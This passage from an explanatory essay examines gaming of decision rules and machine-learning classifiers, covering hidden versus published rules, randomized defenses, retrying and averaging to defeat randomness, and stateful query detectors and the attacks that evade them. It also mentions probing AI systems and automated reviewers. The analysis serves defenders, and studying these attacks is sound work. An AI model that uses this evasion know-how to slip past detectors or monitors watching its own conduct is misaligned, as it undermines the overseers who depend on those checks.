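These borrowers were simulated, and each treated her guess as certain, whereas real people might leave a margin for error. A borrower counted as "qualified" if Prosper's own risk score for her was good, whether or not she repaid. In Geary and Gouk's simulation, by contrast, a secret rule at first did at least as well as a published mixture.

### Preparing for last year's rule

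Some operators publish their old rules but not the current one. A university, for example, may release last year's admission cutoffs and leave applicants to estimate this year's. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that applicants respond to a weighted average of all past rules. The weights are proportional to 1 for the most recent past rule, γ for the one before it, γ² for the one before that, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, represents the length of applicants' memories. Applicants consider little besides last year's rule when γ is near 0, and count all past years almost equally when it is near 1.

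Suppose γ is 0.9 and a university with a long history adopts a new rule. After one year the new rule makes up a tenth of the average, and it doesn't reach half until the seventh year. In the meantime, many applicants are preparing for rules that the university no longer uses.

Shao and colleagues study a university that learns from its mistakes, and they bound how many it might make before it finds a good rule. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies this bound by 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. In others, it multiplies the bound by k, the largest number of different genuine applications that people can make look identical.

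The k arises because an applicant who knows the rule and can't pass it has no reason to change her application, so the university sees what she is really like. If the rule is hidden, she may change her application in the false hope of passing. The university then can't tell which of k possible applications she started with, so it learns less from misjudging her.

If a university could promise at most 20 mistakes with a public rule, the limit with a hidden rule and γ of 0.9 could be on the order of 200. This is a worst-case bound for a university that doesn't randomize and faces the least favorable set of rules and sequence of applicants. Nobody has measured how close actual admissions come to it, so a real university wouldn't necessarily make ten times as many mistakes. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly once applicants responded to it. A university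 that used this rule from the start would make no mistakes, whether the rule was hidden or not. The harm in their model comes from changing a rule while applicants can't see the changes, which is a concern for operators who keep their rules secret and revise them often.

### Who loses when people see a blurred rule

Credit bureaus publish roughly which factors they consider but not how they calculate a score. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, model such partial information as a noisy signal about the scoring rule. They compare two groups, one of which can change its features more easily.

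Suppose each point an applicant gains on some feature, such as how little of her credit limit she uses, is really worth $100 to her. Changing the feature by n points costs $5 × n² in the low-cost group and $10 × n² in the high-cost group. If everyone knows the true value, people in the low-cost group improve by ten points, gaining $1,000 at a cost of $500. Those in the high-cost group improve by five points, gaining $500 at a cost of $250.

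With a blurred rule, some people think a point is worth more than $100 and others think it is worth less. The table shows what happens if they assume the value they see is correct.

| What people think a point is worth | Low-cost group's average net gain | High-cost group's average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $500 | $250 |
| $0 or $200, equally often | $0 | $0 |
| −$100 or $300, equally often | −$1,500 | −$750 |

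The average improvement in each group stays the same, because the people who do too much balance those who do too little. But the cost rises with the square of the change, so the people who do too much add more cost than the others avoid. The low-cost group loses more because it responds more strongly to whatever it sees. Avasarala and colleagues prove that this group's disadvantage grows without limit as the noise increases.

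People who know that their information is unreliable will rely partly on their prior beliefs, which limits the earnings gap between the low-cost and high-cost groups. The gap is often smallest when the operator reveals an intermediate amount of information. Suppose everyone starts out believing, correctly but with great uncertainty, that a point is worth about $100. If the operator reveals nothing, people act on this belief, and the low-cost group earns $500 and the high-cost group $250, the same as if the operator had revealed everything. If the operator instead gives each person a figure that is $160 too high or too low, and people move halfway toward it, they act as if a point were worth either $180 or $20. The low-cost group then earns $180 on average and the high-cost group $90, so the gap falls from $250 to $90.

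Both groups are worse off, however. In this model, the low-cost group's lead shrinks exactly as people's estimates get worse, because mistakes hurt that group more. The gap is smallest at intermediate transparency when a vague hint misleads people more than no hint. If people are already confident, or badly wrong, the gap keeps narrowing as the rule becomes vaguer. An operator who cares about fairness would have to decide whether a smaller gap is worth making both groups worse off, and would need to know what people believed to find the best level of disclosure.

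### Revealing a shortlist of rules

An operator can announce a shortlist of rules it might use, just as a teacher can announce a shortlist of test topics. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the list must include the rule the operator actually uses.

In one of their examples, rescaled here, applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 200. Only those who start with 190 or more are qualified. Raising a score costs $1 a point, and acceptance is worth $100. The best cutoff to announce is 200, but everyone who starts with at least 100 can reach it for $100 or less, so the operator classifies only 55% of applicants correctly.

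Suppose the operator still uses 200 but says only that the cutoff is either 180 or 200, and applicants think that 180 is 90% likely. Someone with 185 would have to pay $15 to reach 200, but the extra 10% chance of acceptance is worth only $10 to her, so she stays at 185. Someone with 195 would pay only $5, so she goes up to 200. Everyone who started at 190 or above gets in and nobody else does, so the operator makes the right decision on every applicant.

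If applicants already considered only these two cutoffs, saying nothing would work equally well. The list is useful when they also consider others. Suppose that before the announcement they gave 150 a 50% chance, 180 a 45% chance and 200 a 5% chance. Without the list, reaching 200 would be worth an extra $5, so qualified people with scores between 190 and 195 wouldn't try, and the operator would wrongly reject them. Ruling out 150 makes the effort worthwhile for them, but it remains too expensive for people below 190.

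This works only as long as applicants misjudge which cutoff is likely. Once enough people with a score of 185 compare their rejections, they will realize that the cutoff is 200, and the operator's accuracy will fall back toward 55%. Until then, applicants who start between 90 and 180, nearly half of the total, each spend up to $90 to reach a score that never gets anyone in.

### A field experiment in Kenya

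In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested hidden and public rules on real people in Kenya, where phone apps decide whom to lend to based on how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. The paper cites a report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in one day.

The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded when they called, texted and used other apps. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people to use their phones like a certain kind of person, such as someone with a high income or a high score on an intelligence test. A survey and test at enrollment had already measured each participant's actual characteristics.

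In the first stage, the researchers measured how hard each behavior was to change by offering small rewards, such as three shillings for every text message sent in the evening, and recording how much people's behavior shifted. Estimates in the paper's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) imply that making a given number of extra calls was about 14 times as costly as sending the same number of extra texts. Complicated patterns, such as variation in the length of someone's calls, were harder to change than simple averages. The researchers then built "strategy-robust" rules, which are designed to account for these changes and generally rely less on behaviors that people can easily fake. They compared these rules with LASSO, a standard method that picks a few useful predictors and assumes that people won't react.

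In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that a participant had, for example, a high income. The app randomly varied the rule and whether the participant could see it. Some participants learned only the goal, while others also got the formula in plain language, such as five shillings for every ten calls, and sliders that showed what they would earn. Nobody who had seen a formula later faced a hidden rule for the same goal.

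Disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and of the robust rules by 9.3%. The 9.3% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1% to 18%, but designing the rules for disclosure seems to have prevented more than half of the loss. All the rules predicted rather weakly even before disclosure. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, phone use explained between 2% and 15% of the variation in the characteristics the researchers tried to predict.

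Secrecy helped the operator here but did harm in the Prosper simulation. One likely reason is that the Kenyan payments mostly rose gradually, so a participant who made too few calls earned slightly less instead of missing a cutoff and getting nothing. Participants who saw only the goal also had little chance to learn the formula. A lender's customers would have months to compare results, which should make secrecy less valuable over time. But they would also have more than $10 at stake, so they might game a published rule harder than the participants did.

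Operators who rely on secrecy often retrain their rules as people adapt. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 before anyone reacted to it and about 4,200 afterward. When the rule was retrained on the manipulated data, the weight it gave to the easily faked behavior swung between large and nearly zero, and after 1,000 rounds the error was still above 1,000. The strategy-robust rule had an error of about 7 both before and after people reacted. The researchers chose a case where manipulation matters a great deal, so the simulation illustrates how retraining can fail but doesn't measure how often that happens.

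### Gaming and improvement

The participants in Kenya gamed the rule by making more phone calls, which didn't make them high earners. Gaming changes what a rule measures without changing what the operator wants to know, while improvement changes both. Avasarala and colleagues give the example of a borrower who opens a credit card she doesn't need so that she seems to use less of her available credit. If she instead learns to repay her loans on time, she becomes a better customer.

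Hiding a lender's requirement discourages applicants from becoming more reliable as well as from faking reliability. Suppose the lender requires a year of on-time payments, and 20% of the applicants without such a record would default. If the lender publishes the requirement, 100 of them build up a record. If they do so by learning to budget, and their default rate falls to 5%, the lender gains 95 customers who repay and five who default. If they instead borrow from a loan app to make each payment, 20 of them will still default, and the lender will have mistaken all 100 for safe borrowers.

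Neither the price of opacity nor the Kenyan estimate includes this loss of improvement. The price of opacity treats each person as qualified or unqualified from the start, whatever she does. Björkegren and colleagues say the model behind the Kenyan estimate doesn't cover behaviors that affect the outcome itself, and they note that an exam can be worth gaming if students respond by learning the subject. Both measures therefore understate the case for publishing a rule where people can improve.

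The same announcement can encourage both kinds of effort. A candidate who knows that an interview will cover a certain topic may study it or, as Cohen and colleagues point out, memorize solutions to common questions. The choice depends on which is easier, so an operator can safely publish a requirement that is easier to meet than to fake. For example, if a search engine announces that it checks the weights that shops give for their shoes, the easiest response is to weigh the shoes, whereas shops can most easily respond to an announcement that it counts the word "lightweight" by adding the word.

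Gaming can even help an operator if the people it is looking for can game more easily than others. In Kenya, participants who described themselves as good with technology changed their behavior more easily. This made them harder to classify by income, but it would have helped an employer looking for people with technical skills.

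## How repeated probing wears down randomness and secrecy

A manipulator who loses one random draw can often try again. The odds for random panels apply when there is one draw per decision, but most search engines and AI systems will answer the same question as often as someone asks it. She can repeat a query until a draw happens to favor her, or she can average many answers to cancel out the randomness and see how the system responds to a change she has made.

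### Trying again until the draw is favorable

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. A manipulator who has corrupted ten of 100 sources wins 0.66% of random panels of five, so her first win takes about 151 tries on average. She has an even chance of winning within 104 tries and a 95% chance within 450.

Suppose that corrupting a source still costs $1,000 and that one win is enough. She might want a pass from an automated reviewer, for example, and can throw away the failures. The cheaper each try is, the fewer sources she needs to corrupt:

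| Cost of each try | Sources to corrupt | Average tries needed | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one try allowed | 72 | – | $83,000 |
| $1,000 | 26 | 9 | $35,200 |
| $100 | 14 | 53 | $19,300 |
| $1 | 5 | 1,668 | $6,700 |
| $0.10 | 4 | 4,106 | $4,400 |

The same attack costs $3,000 against a fixed panel that everyone knows. The lottery makes it nearly 28 times as expensive if the attacker has a single try, but only about one and a half times as expensive if each try costs ten cents. If tries were free and unlimited, the lottery would add nothing to the cost.

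Retrying helps only someone who can discard unfavorable results. A shoe company can ask a shopping assistant for advice 151 times and expect one answer in its favor, but each customer's question gets its own random draw, so only 0.66% of customers' answers favor the company. An operator who makes one decision per case can also prevent retries by reusing the first draw, as a bank could do for each applicant.

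### Guessing a secret

Secrecy wears down in a similar way. Suppose an exchange secretly picks one of ten weather stations and keeps using it, and a bettor can warm one thermometer a day. She never has to try the same station twice, so she is equally likely to find the right one on any of the first ten days. She needs 5.5 days on average, or (N + 1)/2 for N stations. If the exchange instead redraws the station every day, she learns nothing from earlier failures about which station it will use next. She has a one-in-ten chance each day, so her first win takes ten days on average, or N. There is a 35% chance that she still hasn't won after ten days, by which time she would certainly have found a fixed station.

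Redrawing after every guess therefore roughly doubles the work needed for a first success. This result is well known from work on computer memory. Many software attacks work only if the attacker knows where particular code sits in memory, so operating systems began to put the code in a random place each time a program starts. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested this defense on a web server running on 32-bit Linux.

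The attacker had to guess a position with 16 random bits, or 65,536 possibilities. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, but the server replaced it with one that had the same layout. Finding the position therefore takes 32,768 guesses on average, and the whole attack took an average of 216 seconds. If the server had chosen a new layout after every crash, the average would have been 65,536 guesses, or a little over seven minutes at the same speed.

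Adding one random bit would have helped as much as redrawing, because each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Shacham and colleagues concluded that defenders should enlarge the pool instead of redrawing more often. Their 32-bit system had room for at most four more bits, which would have lengthened the attack to about an hour. 64-bit machines have room for many more, and with 40 random bits, an attack at the same speed would take more than a century on average.

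People who choose sources can't enlarge their pools so easily. There are 75 million ways to draw five sources from 100, which is about 26 bits of randomness. But the manipulator only needs a panel that favors her, and her chance of getting one is about 1 in 151, which is equivalent to guessing a little over seven bits.

### When redrawing does more than double the work

A bettor has to win each new contract, whereas an intruder who gets into a server once may be able to stay there. If the exchange never changes its secret station, she finds it after 5.5 days on average and then wins every day. Over 100 days she can expect to win 95.5 times, compared with ten times if the exchange redraws daily. Redrawing nearly doubles the wait for her first win, but it cuts her expected wins by almost 90%. It also limits the damage from leaks, as Shacham and colleagues point out, because a leaked layout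 is useless after the next draw.

The factor of two also assumes that each guess tests a single possibility. Suppose a shopping assistant secretly relies on one of 1,000 review pages, and a manipulator can add a harmless phrase to any of them. She adds it to 500 pages and checks whether it affects the answer. Either result rules out half of the pages, so she repeats the test on the rest and finds the right page after about ten probes, compared with about 500 if she tested one page at a time. This method reduces the number of probes but not the number of edits, which comes to about 1,000, so it suits someone who can edit pages easily but has to wait a long time for each result.

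The simulated applicants in Geary and Gouk's experiment learned quickly for a similar reason. Each reported result could count against several of the six candidate rules at once. The more possibilities a manipulator can eliminate with one probe, the more the operator gains by redrawing, which makes the manipulator's earlier results useless.

### Averaging out the noise

The shop owner who rewrites her page's title has a different problem. She wants to know whether the new title is better, and a random ranking makes this hard to see. Suppose her page's position varies from one query to the next with a standard deviation of five places, so that about two-thirds of the results fall within five places of the average. She wants to detect an improvement of one place. The usual formula for comparing two averages gives

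observations for each title = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (noise ÷ improvement)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the titles are equally good. The 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of noticing the improvement if it is real. With noise of five places and an improvement of one place, she needs about 392 observations for each title, or 784 in all. Doubling the noise to ten places quadruples the number to about 1,570 for each title.

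By the same formula, if the new title raises the page by five places, 16 observations for each title are enough to detect the effect. A manipulator therefore needs many observations to fine-tune a page when the ranking is noisy, but can still discover any trick that works well.

The figure of 392 is also based on a scientific standard of proof, which a manipulator doesn't need. After 50 observations of each title, the better one will have the better average 84% of the time. Someone who tests dozens of small changes can tolerate being wrong about one in six. Even the full 784 queries would come to only 78 cents if each query cost a tenth of a cent.

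The operator can add only so much noise, because searchers see it too. A search engine that shuffled its results by five places would often push the best page off the top of the list. If it limited the noise to one place, the shop owner could detect a one-place improvement with 16 observations of each title.

### Averaging against an image classifier

Researchers have measured the effect of averaging on image classifiers, which label pictures and usually give a confidence score for each label. An attacker wants a picture that looks the same to people but gets the wrong label. She changes a few pixels and checks whether the correct label's score has fallen. If it has, she keeps the change and tries another, much as the shop owner does with her title.

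*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports tests of one such attack against several randomized defenses. Without a defense, the attack fooled the classifier on every picture after about 115 queries on average. An older defense, which adds a little random noise to each picture before classifying it, cut the success rate to 57% when the attacker relied on a single answer at each step. Asking ten times at every step and averaging the answers raised the success rate to 83%, but successful attacks then took about 1,800 queries, roughly 16 times as many as without a defense. With 25 answers per step, the success rate rose to 97%.

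Dashtbani and colleagues propose a different defense, which multiplies the classifier's scores by a random factor. The label with the highest score stays the same, so the defense doesn't affect people who need only the label. The attack succeeded 36–40% of the time with one answer per step, depending on the range of the random factor, 43–55% with ten answers, and 62–76% with 25 to 100.

The new defense resisted attacks better, though most still succeeded once the attacker averaged enough answers. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated observations could remove the randomness altogether. Their defense also does little against attacks that use only the label, not the scores, but these already need many more queries.

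### How often to redraw

Averaging works because each repeated query brings new noise. An operator can avoid this by drawing once and reusing the result.

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, study a company that wants to stop rivals from copying its image classifier by collecting its answers. The company distorts the probabilities it reports, so a copy trained on them learns incorrectly. In one version, it randomly picks some pictures and distorts their probabilities so strongly that the top label may change. It makes this random choice once for each picture, not once for each query, so a rival who resubmits a picture gets the same answer and cannot average out the distortion.

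In one test, the company selected 10% of pictures in this way. Its own accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points, while the accuracy of the best copy a rival could make fell by about 8.5, so the company gave up considerable accuracy for a small advantage. A customer whose picture was selected also gets the same wrong label every time.

An operator could also draw once for each user or once a day for everybody. Nobody appears to have tested these options against each other, but the shop owner's 784 observations give a rough comparison:

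| The operator redraws | To get a new draw, she must | 784 observations require | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every query | Ask again | 784 queries | Easiest to retry and to average |
| Once per user | Open another account | 784 accounts | Users get different answers to the same question |
| Once per question | Reword the question | 784 wordings | Some questions always get a worse answer |
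| Once a day for everyone | Wait | 784 days | She can exploit the draw for the rest of the day |

If the shop owner can test only one title at a time, a daily draw looks strongest, since it would turn a test that takes minutes into one that takes more than two years. But if she puts the two titles on similar pages and the day's draw affects both in the same way, the noise cancels out of the comparison, and a single day might be enough.

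A daily draw also gives her time to learn what the operator has drawn and act on it. The danger depends on how soon her change to a source takes effect. A search engine may take days to reread a page she has rewritten, and by then the draw will have changed, but warming a thermometer takes only minutes. A search engine that redraws daily can therefore tolerate some leaks, but a weather exchange that does so can't.

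An operator can combine these methods by calculating the draw from a secret key, the question and the week. Everyone who asks the same question in the same week then gets the same result, and a page that wasn't drawn one week can be drawn the next. Rewording the question would still produce a new draw, unless the operator treats similar questions as one.

### Early tests that flattered randomness

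In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that randomness would protect classifiers even from attackers who knew how the classifiers worked. For example, *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) reported that randomness made filters for spam and network intrusions more robust.

Much of the apparent protection came from weak tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defenses accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. They defeated six completely and one partly. One of the six resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one, covering more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and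 colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted a success only if the classifier got the same picture wrong in all ten of ten trials. Averaging over ten random draws at each step of the attack was enough to defeat another randomized defense.

According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), researchers are finding that language model defenses, too, can look strong until someone tests them with an attack that adapts to the defense.

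Random defenses are still difficult to evaluate. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) presents a randomized classifier that is 87% accurate when not under attack. Its accuracy under attack fell steadily as the attacker took more steps, and the paper cautions that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

Randomness can also make an attack look more effective than it is. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reran pictures from an earlier attack through the random defense, and the classifier got substantially more of them right than the original results had suggested. An altered picture that succeeds once may have done so because of a favorable random draw, so an attacker who needs it to work every time has to keep testing it.

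### The cost of facing a persistent attacker

Randomness can also make a classifier weaker against repeated attempts. Suppose a randomized classifier has a 90% chance of being right each time it sees any of 100 pictures, while a fixed one is always right on 90 of them and always wrong on the other ten. Both are right 90% of the time on a first try. If an attacker submits each picture ten times and wins if the classifier is wrong even once, the fixed classifier still withstands the attack on 90 pictures. The randomized one gets a given picture right ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so it withstands the attack on only about 35.

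*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor," after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't have to improve the picture between tries or see any confidence scores. If the classifier has a chance p of getting a picture right, its chance of getting it right N times in a row is p^N, which shrinks toward zero as N grows unless p is exactly 1.

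Researchers measured this effect on a randomized defense that labels many noisy copies of a picture and picks the most common label. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting, the randomized version did worse at every setting tested, including the 100 copies its designers had used.

Lucas and colleagues also asked whether randomness helps against attackers who know the defense but don't resubmit. They fixed the noise in three randomized defenses and attacked them again. Two performed about as well as before, though one of these, the majority-vote defense, needed at least five copies to do so. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Under attack, it got 88% of pictures right with random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With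 three patterns, it did as well as with random noise. Most of the protection therefore came from the cleaning, and the rest came from varying the noise among a few patterns.

Even that remaining benefit is uncertain, because the attack in this comparison was probably too weak. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) re-tested DiffPure with a more exact attack and found it less robust than its designers had claimed. In *ADBM* (2024), DiffPure got only about 41–46% of pictures right under a similarly thorough attack. Some of the gap between 67% and 88% may therefore come from the difficulty of attacking a random system properly rather than from real protection.

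### Why a mixture can still beat any single rule

The theory is more favorable to randomness. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any fixed classifier there is a mixture of classifiers that does better against the worst attack. The attacker in the paper's model knows the classifiers and their probabilities, but she incurs a penalty for every change, so she makes only changes whose benefit to her outweighs the penalty.

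For example, suppose a rule labels everything on one side of a line "cat" and everything on the other side "dog." An attacker moves each cat picture that is close enough to the line over to the dog side. This removes the cats from the strip next to the line on the cat side, so any picture still there is more likely to be a dog. A second rule that labels this strip "dog" would do better than the first. But if the defender switched to the second rule permanently, the attacker would adapt to it, and the defender would want to switch again. By using the second rule only some of the time, the defender gets part of its benefit without giving the attacker a fixed line to cross.

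Pinot and colleagues then built a mixture of two classifiers. Under attack, it got 55% of pictures right, compared with 42% for a standard method that trains one classifier on attacked pictures. The proof is more reliable than the 55% figure, because tests of random defenses have often turned out to be too easy. But the proof doesn't mean that every mixture helps. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) works out when choosing one of several classifiers at random is useful and how to set the odds.

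The proof is consistent with the nag factor because Pinot and colleagues count how many decisions the classifier gets right, while Lucas and colleagues measure whether the attacker ever succeeds. Suppose a manipulated page fools one of two ranking rules, and the search engine tosses a coin to choose between them for each query. If a million people search, half of them see the manipulated result instead of all of them. But if the manipulator needs to succeed only once and can repeat the query, she will need two tries on average. She would never succeed if the search engine used only the rule that resists her page.

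An operator should therefore consider who bears the harm. If each answer affects one person, as in search, a mixture can limit the harm by reducing the share of manipulated answers. But the operator should draw once and keep the result if a single success gives the manipulator everything she wants, as with a certificate or a settled bet.

### Randomized smoothing

The majority-vote defense that Lucas and colleagues tested is called randomized smoothing, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, labels them all and reports the most common label. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original and altered pictures look much alike, so the vote can't shift very far.

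If the noise follows a bell curve, we can calculate exactly how much an attacker can reduce a label's share by changing the picture. Suppose that 90% of all noisy copies of a picture get the label "cat." A change of half the noise's standard deviation can reduce this share to no lower than 78%, and a change of one standard deviation to no lower than 61%. The attacker needs a change of at least 1.28 standard deviations to bring it down to 50%, so any smaller change leaves "cat" with a majority.

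This guarantee holds even if she knows the classifier, the amount of noise and the number of copies, as long as the noise itself is new each time. Lucas and colleagues note that if the operator always uses the same noise and she knows it, the guarantee no longer applies, because she can tailor her change to those copies. In their tests, reusing known noise made almost no practical difference when the operator used at least five copies, but they knew of no proof that it never would.

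An attacker can still retry until the vote goes wrong by chance. If she has brought the cat share down to 61% and the operator takes 100 copies, roughly one vote in 100 will go the wrong way, so she would probably find one within a few hundred tries. With 1,000 copies, the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a billion, because the operator has averaged out nearly all the noise before answering. Retrying is then very unlikely to help. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that an operator can draw the noise in advance, take a majority vote over it and keep the performance of a randomized classifier without any randomness at query time.

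An operator can apply the same idea to sources by drawing many panels of five instead of one and using the result that most of them reach. A manipulator with ten corrupted sources will almost never sway most of the panels, however often she repeats the query. To do that, she would have to corrupt about half of the pool, which would cost about $50,000.

That is less than the $83,000 she would need against a single panel if she had only one try, but more than ten times the $4,400 she would need if she could retry for ten cents. In exchange, the operator has to consult nearly all 100 sources for each answer instead of five. This may be practical if reading a source takes a fraction of a second, but if it takes an auditor a week, the operator will have to rely on a small panel and find another way to stop people from trying again.

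## Limiting, delaying and detecting probes

An operator who can't consult the whole pool for every answer can instead limit how often people ask. The shop owner who wants to detect a one-place improvement in a noisy ranking needs 784 observations, which she could collect in minutes without a limit. If the search engine allows each account 100 queries a day, she needs eight days with one account, but less than half a day with 20. The limit therefore raises the cost of probing quickly by roughly the price of the extra accounts.

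### The price of an account

She can also trade money against time. Suppose that each day of waiting costs her $50 in lost sales. With n accounts, the test costs her

n × price of an account + $50 × 7.84 ÷ n.

The table shows her cheapest plan at different prices.

| Price of an account | Accounts she buys | Days the test takes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20 | 0.4 | $40 |
| $10 | 6 | 1.3 | $125 |
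| $50 | 3 | 2.6 | $281 |
| $200 | 1 | 7.8 | $592 |

Making accounts 50 times as expensive raises an attacker's cost only sevenfold, because she buys fewer accounts and waits longer. She can also reuse the accounts in later tests, so her cost per test keeps falling unless the operator finds and closes them.

Many accounts under one person's control are called Sybil accounts. John Douceur, who introduced the term to computer science in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that a system can't realistically rule them out unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity. Most operators accept weaker evidence of identity, such as a phone number or a payment card. The fraudster in Kenya who worked out a lender's rule got past such a check with 30 SIM cards.

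Stricter checks also burden people who aren't probing. If a million users each spend two minutes proving who they are, they lose about 33,000 hours in total. If 2% don't have the right document, 20,000 people lose access. That is a lot to impose on users just to raise one shop owner's cost from $40 to $281, though it may be reasonable when thousands of people are probing or when a successful attack does serious harm. A bank has to check its customers' identities anyway, so it can limit applications per person at little extra cost. A search engine that people use without logging in can only limit searches per internet address, and a prober can easily rent more addresses.

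Lowering the limit has a similar drawback. At ten queries a day, one account would need 79 days for the test, but many ordinary people search more than ten times a day.

### Recognizing a series of probes

An operator can look for patterns in queries instead of counting them. In stateful detection, the operator records past queries to recognize a series that looks like probing. Most of the research concerns attacks on image classifiers. An attacker keeps altering the same picture, so her queries are far more alike than those of ordinary customers, who send unrelated pictures.

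Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that works in three steps:

1. It stores each picture an account sends as a list of 256 numbers. A neural network computes the numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists, even if someone has rotated or brightened one of them.
2. It compares each new picture with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and averages the distances.
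3. If the average falls below a threshold, it reports an attack and the operator closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary pictures would cause a false alarm.

The researchers measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts the attacker had closed. One standard attack needed about 14,700 queries to get a picture misclassified and lost 288 accounts, and another lost more than 6,000. When the researchers disguised the queries to evade their own detector, their most effective version still lost 97 accounts per success. They estimated that avoiding detection altogether would cost an attacker about $1,500 in query fees, compared with $20 without a detector.

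This detector looks at each account separately, so an attacker can evade it by spreading her queries across many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts. It reduces each picture to 50 short codes, each calculated from a small piece of the picture, and flags the picture if more than half of its codes match those of an earlier one. It can search a large record of codes in a few milliseconds. When it finds a match, it refuses to answer but leaves the account open, since the attacker could easily get another.

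Blacklight stopped all five attacks that its designers tried on four image datasets, in runs of up to 100,000 queries. Its main weakness seemed to be the need to clear its record periodically. An attacker could stop whenever Blacklight refused a query and resume after the record was next cleared. If the operator cleared the record once a day, the fastest attack would take an average of 1,092 days.

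### What a refusal reveals

That estimate was based on attackers who only wait after a refusal, but they can also learn from it. A refusal shows that the detector classified two pictures as similar, so after enough refusals, an attacker knows roughly how different her queries have to be. Attackers can therefore learn the detector's secret rule by probing, as they can with a secret ranking formula.

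In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four detectors against attacks that learn from refusals or closed accounts. On every dataset, each detector that refuses queries let at least one attack succeed 99% of the time or more.

| Defense | Designers' result | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts (Chen and colleagues) | 97 accounts lost to the best disguised attack | 98–100% success with 2 to 21 accounts |
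| Refusing queries (Blacklight), small pictures | No success within 100,000 queries, or about three years with daily clearing | 99% success after about 1,540 queries |

The account figures aren't fully comparable, because the attacks that needed only two or three accounts succeeded with any wrong label, while the 97-account attack had to produce a particular one. An older attack with that harder goal needed 18 accounts, but it used the classifier's confidence scores, which Chen and colleagues had withheld. Two newer attacks with the same goal needed 19 and 21 accounts and use far fewer queries than the attacks of 2019, so an operator who relies on a detector also relies on attackers not finding more efficient methods.

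Without Blacklight, the attack in the second row takes about 900 queries. Blacklight therefore added around 640 queries, which would cost less than a dollar at typical prices. The largest cost increase that Feng and colleagues found was about $18. That could still deter someone who makes thousands of altered pictures for a few cents' profit each, but not someone who needs only one.

Simple repairs didn't help much. A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary pictures, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When the researchers combined Blacklight with another detector, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time. An operator could also answer randomly instead of refusing, so that the attacker doesn't know when she has been detected. Feng and colleagues argue that she could recognize the random answers from their distribution. A random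 answer might also happen to be the wrong label she was trying to get.

Delay is a more promising way to hide what triggered the detector. Chen and colleagues suggested closing a suspicious account only when it reaches one of several preset numbers of queries, each 10% higher than the last. The attacker then can't tell which query led to the closure. But she gets up to 10% more queries from each account, which would reduce the number of accounts she needs from 97 to about 88.

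### Ordinary queries that look like probes

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector can flag mostly innocent queries, because probes are rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million queries a day, of which 10,000 are probes. A detector that catches every probe would also flag about 100,000 ordinary queries, so only one flagged query in 11 would be a probe. Refusing an ordinary query may be a small nuisance, but closing an account because of a flag would usually punish the wrong person.

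Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove that for a general class of similarity-based detectors, reducing false alarms also lowers the maximum share of probes that the detector can catch. The trade-off gets worse as the attacker makes her queries less alike, and tests on up to a million pictures showed the same pattern.

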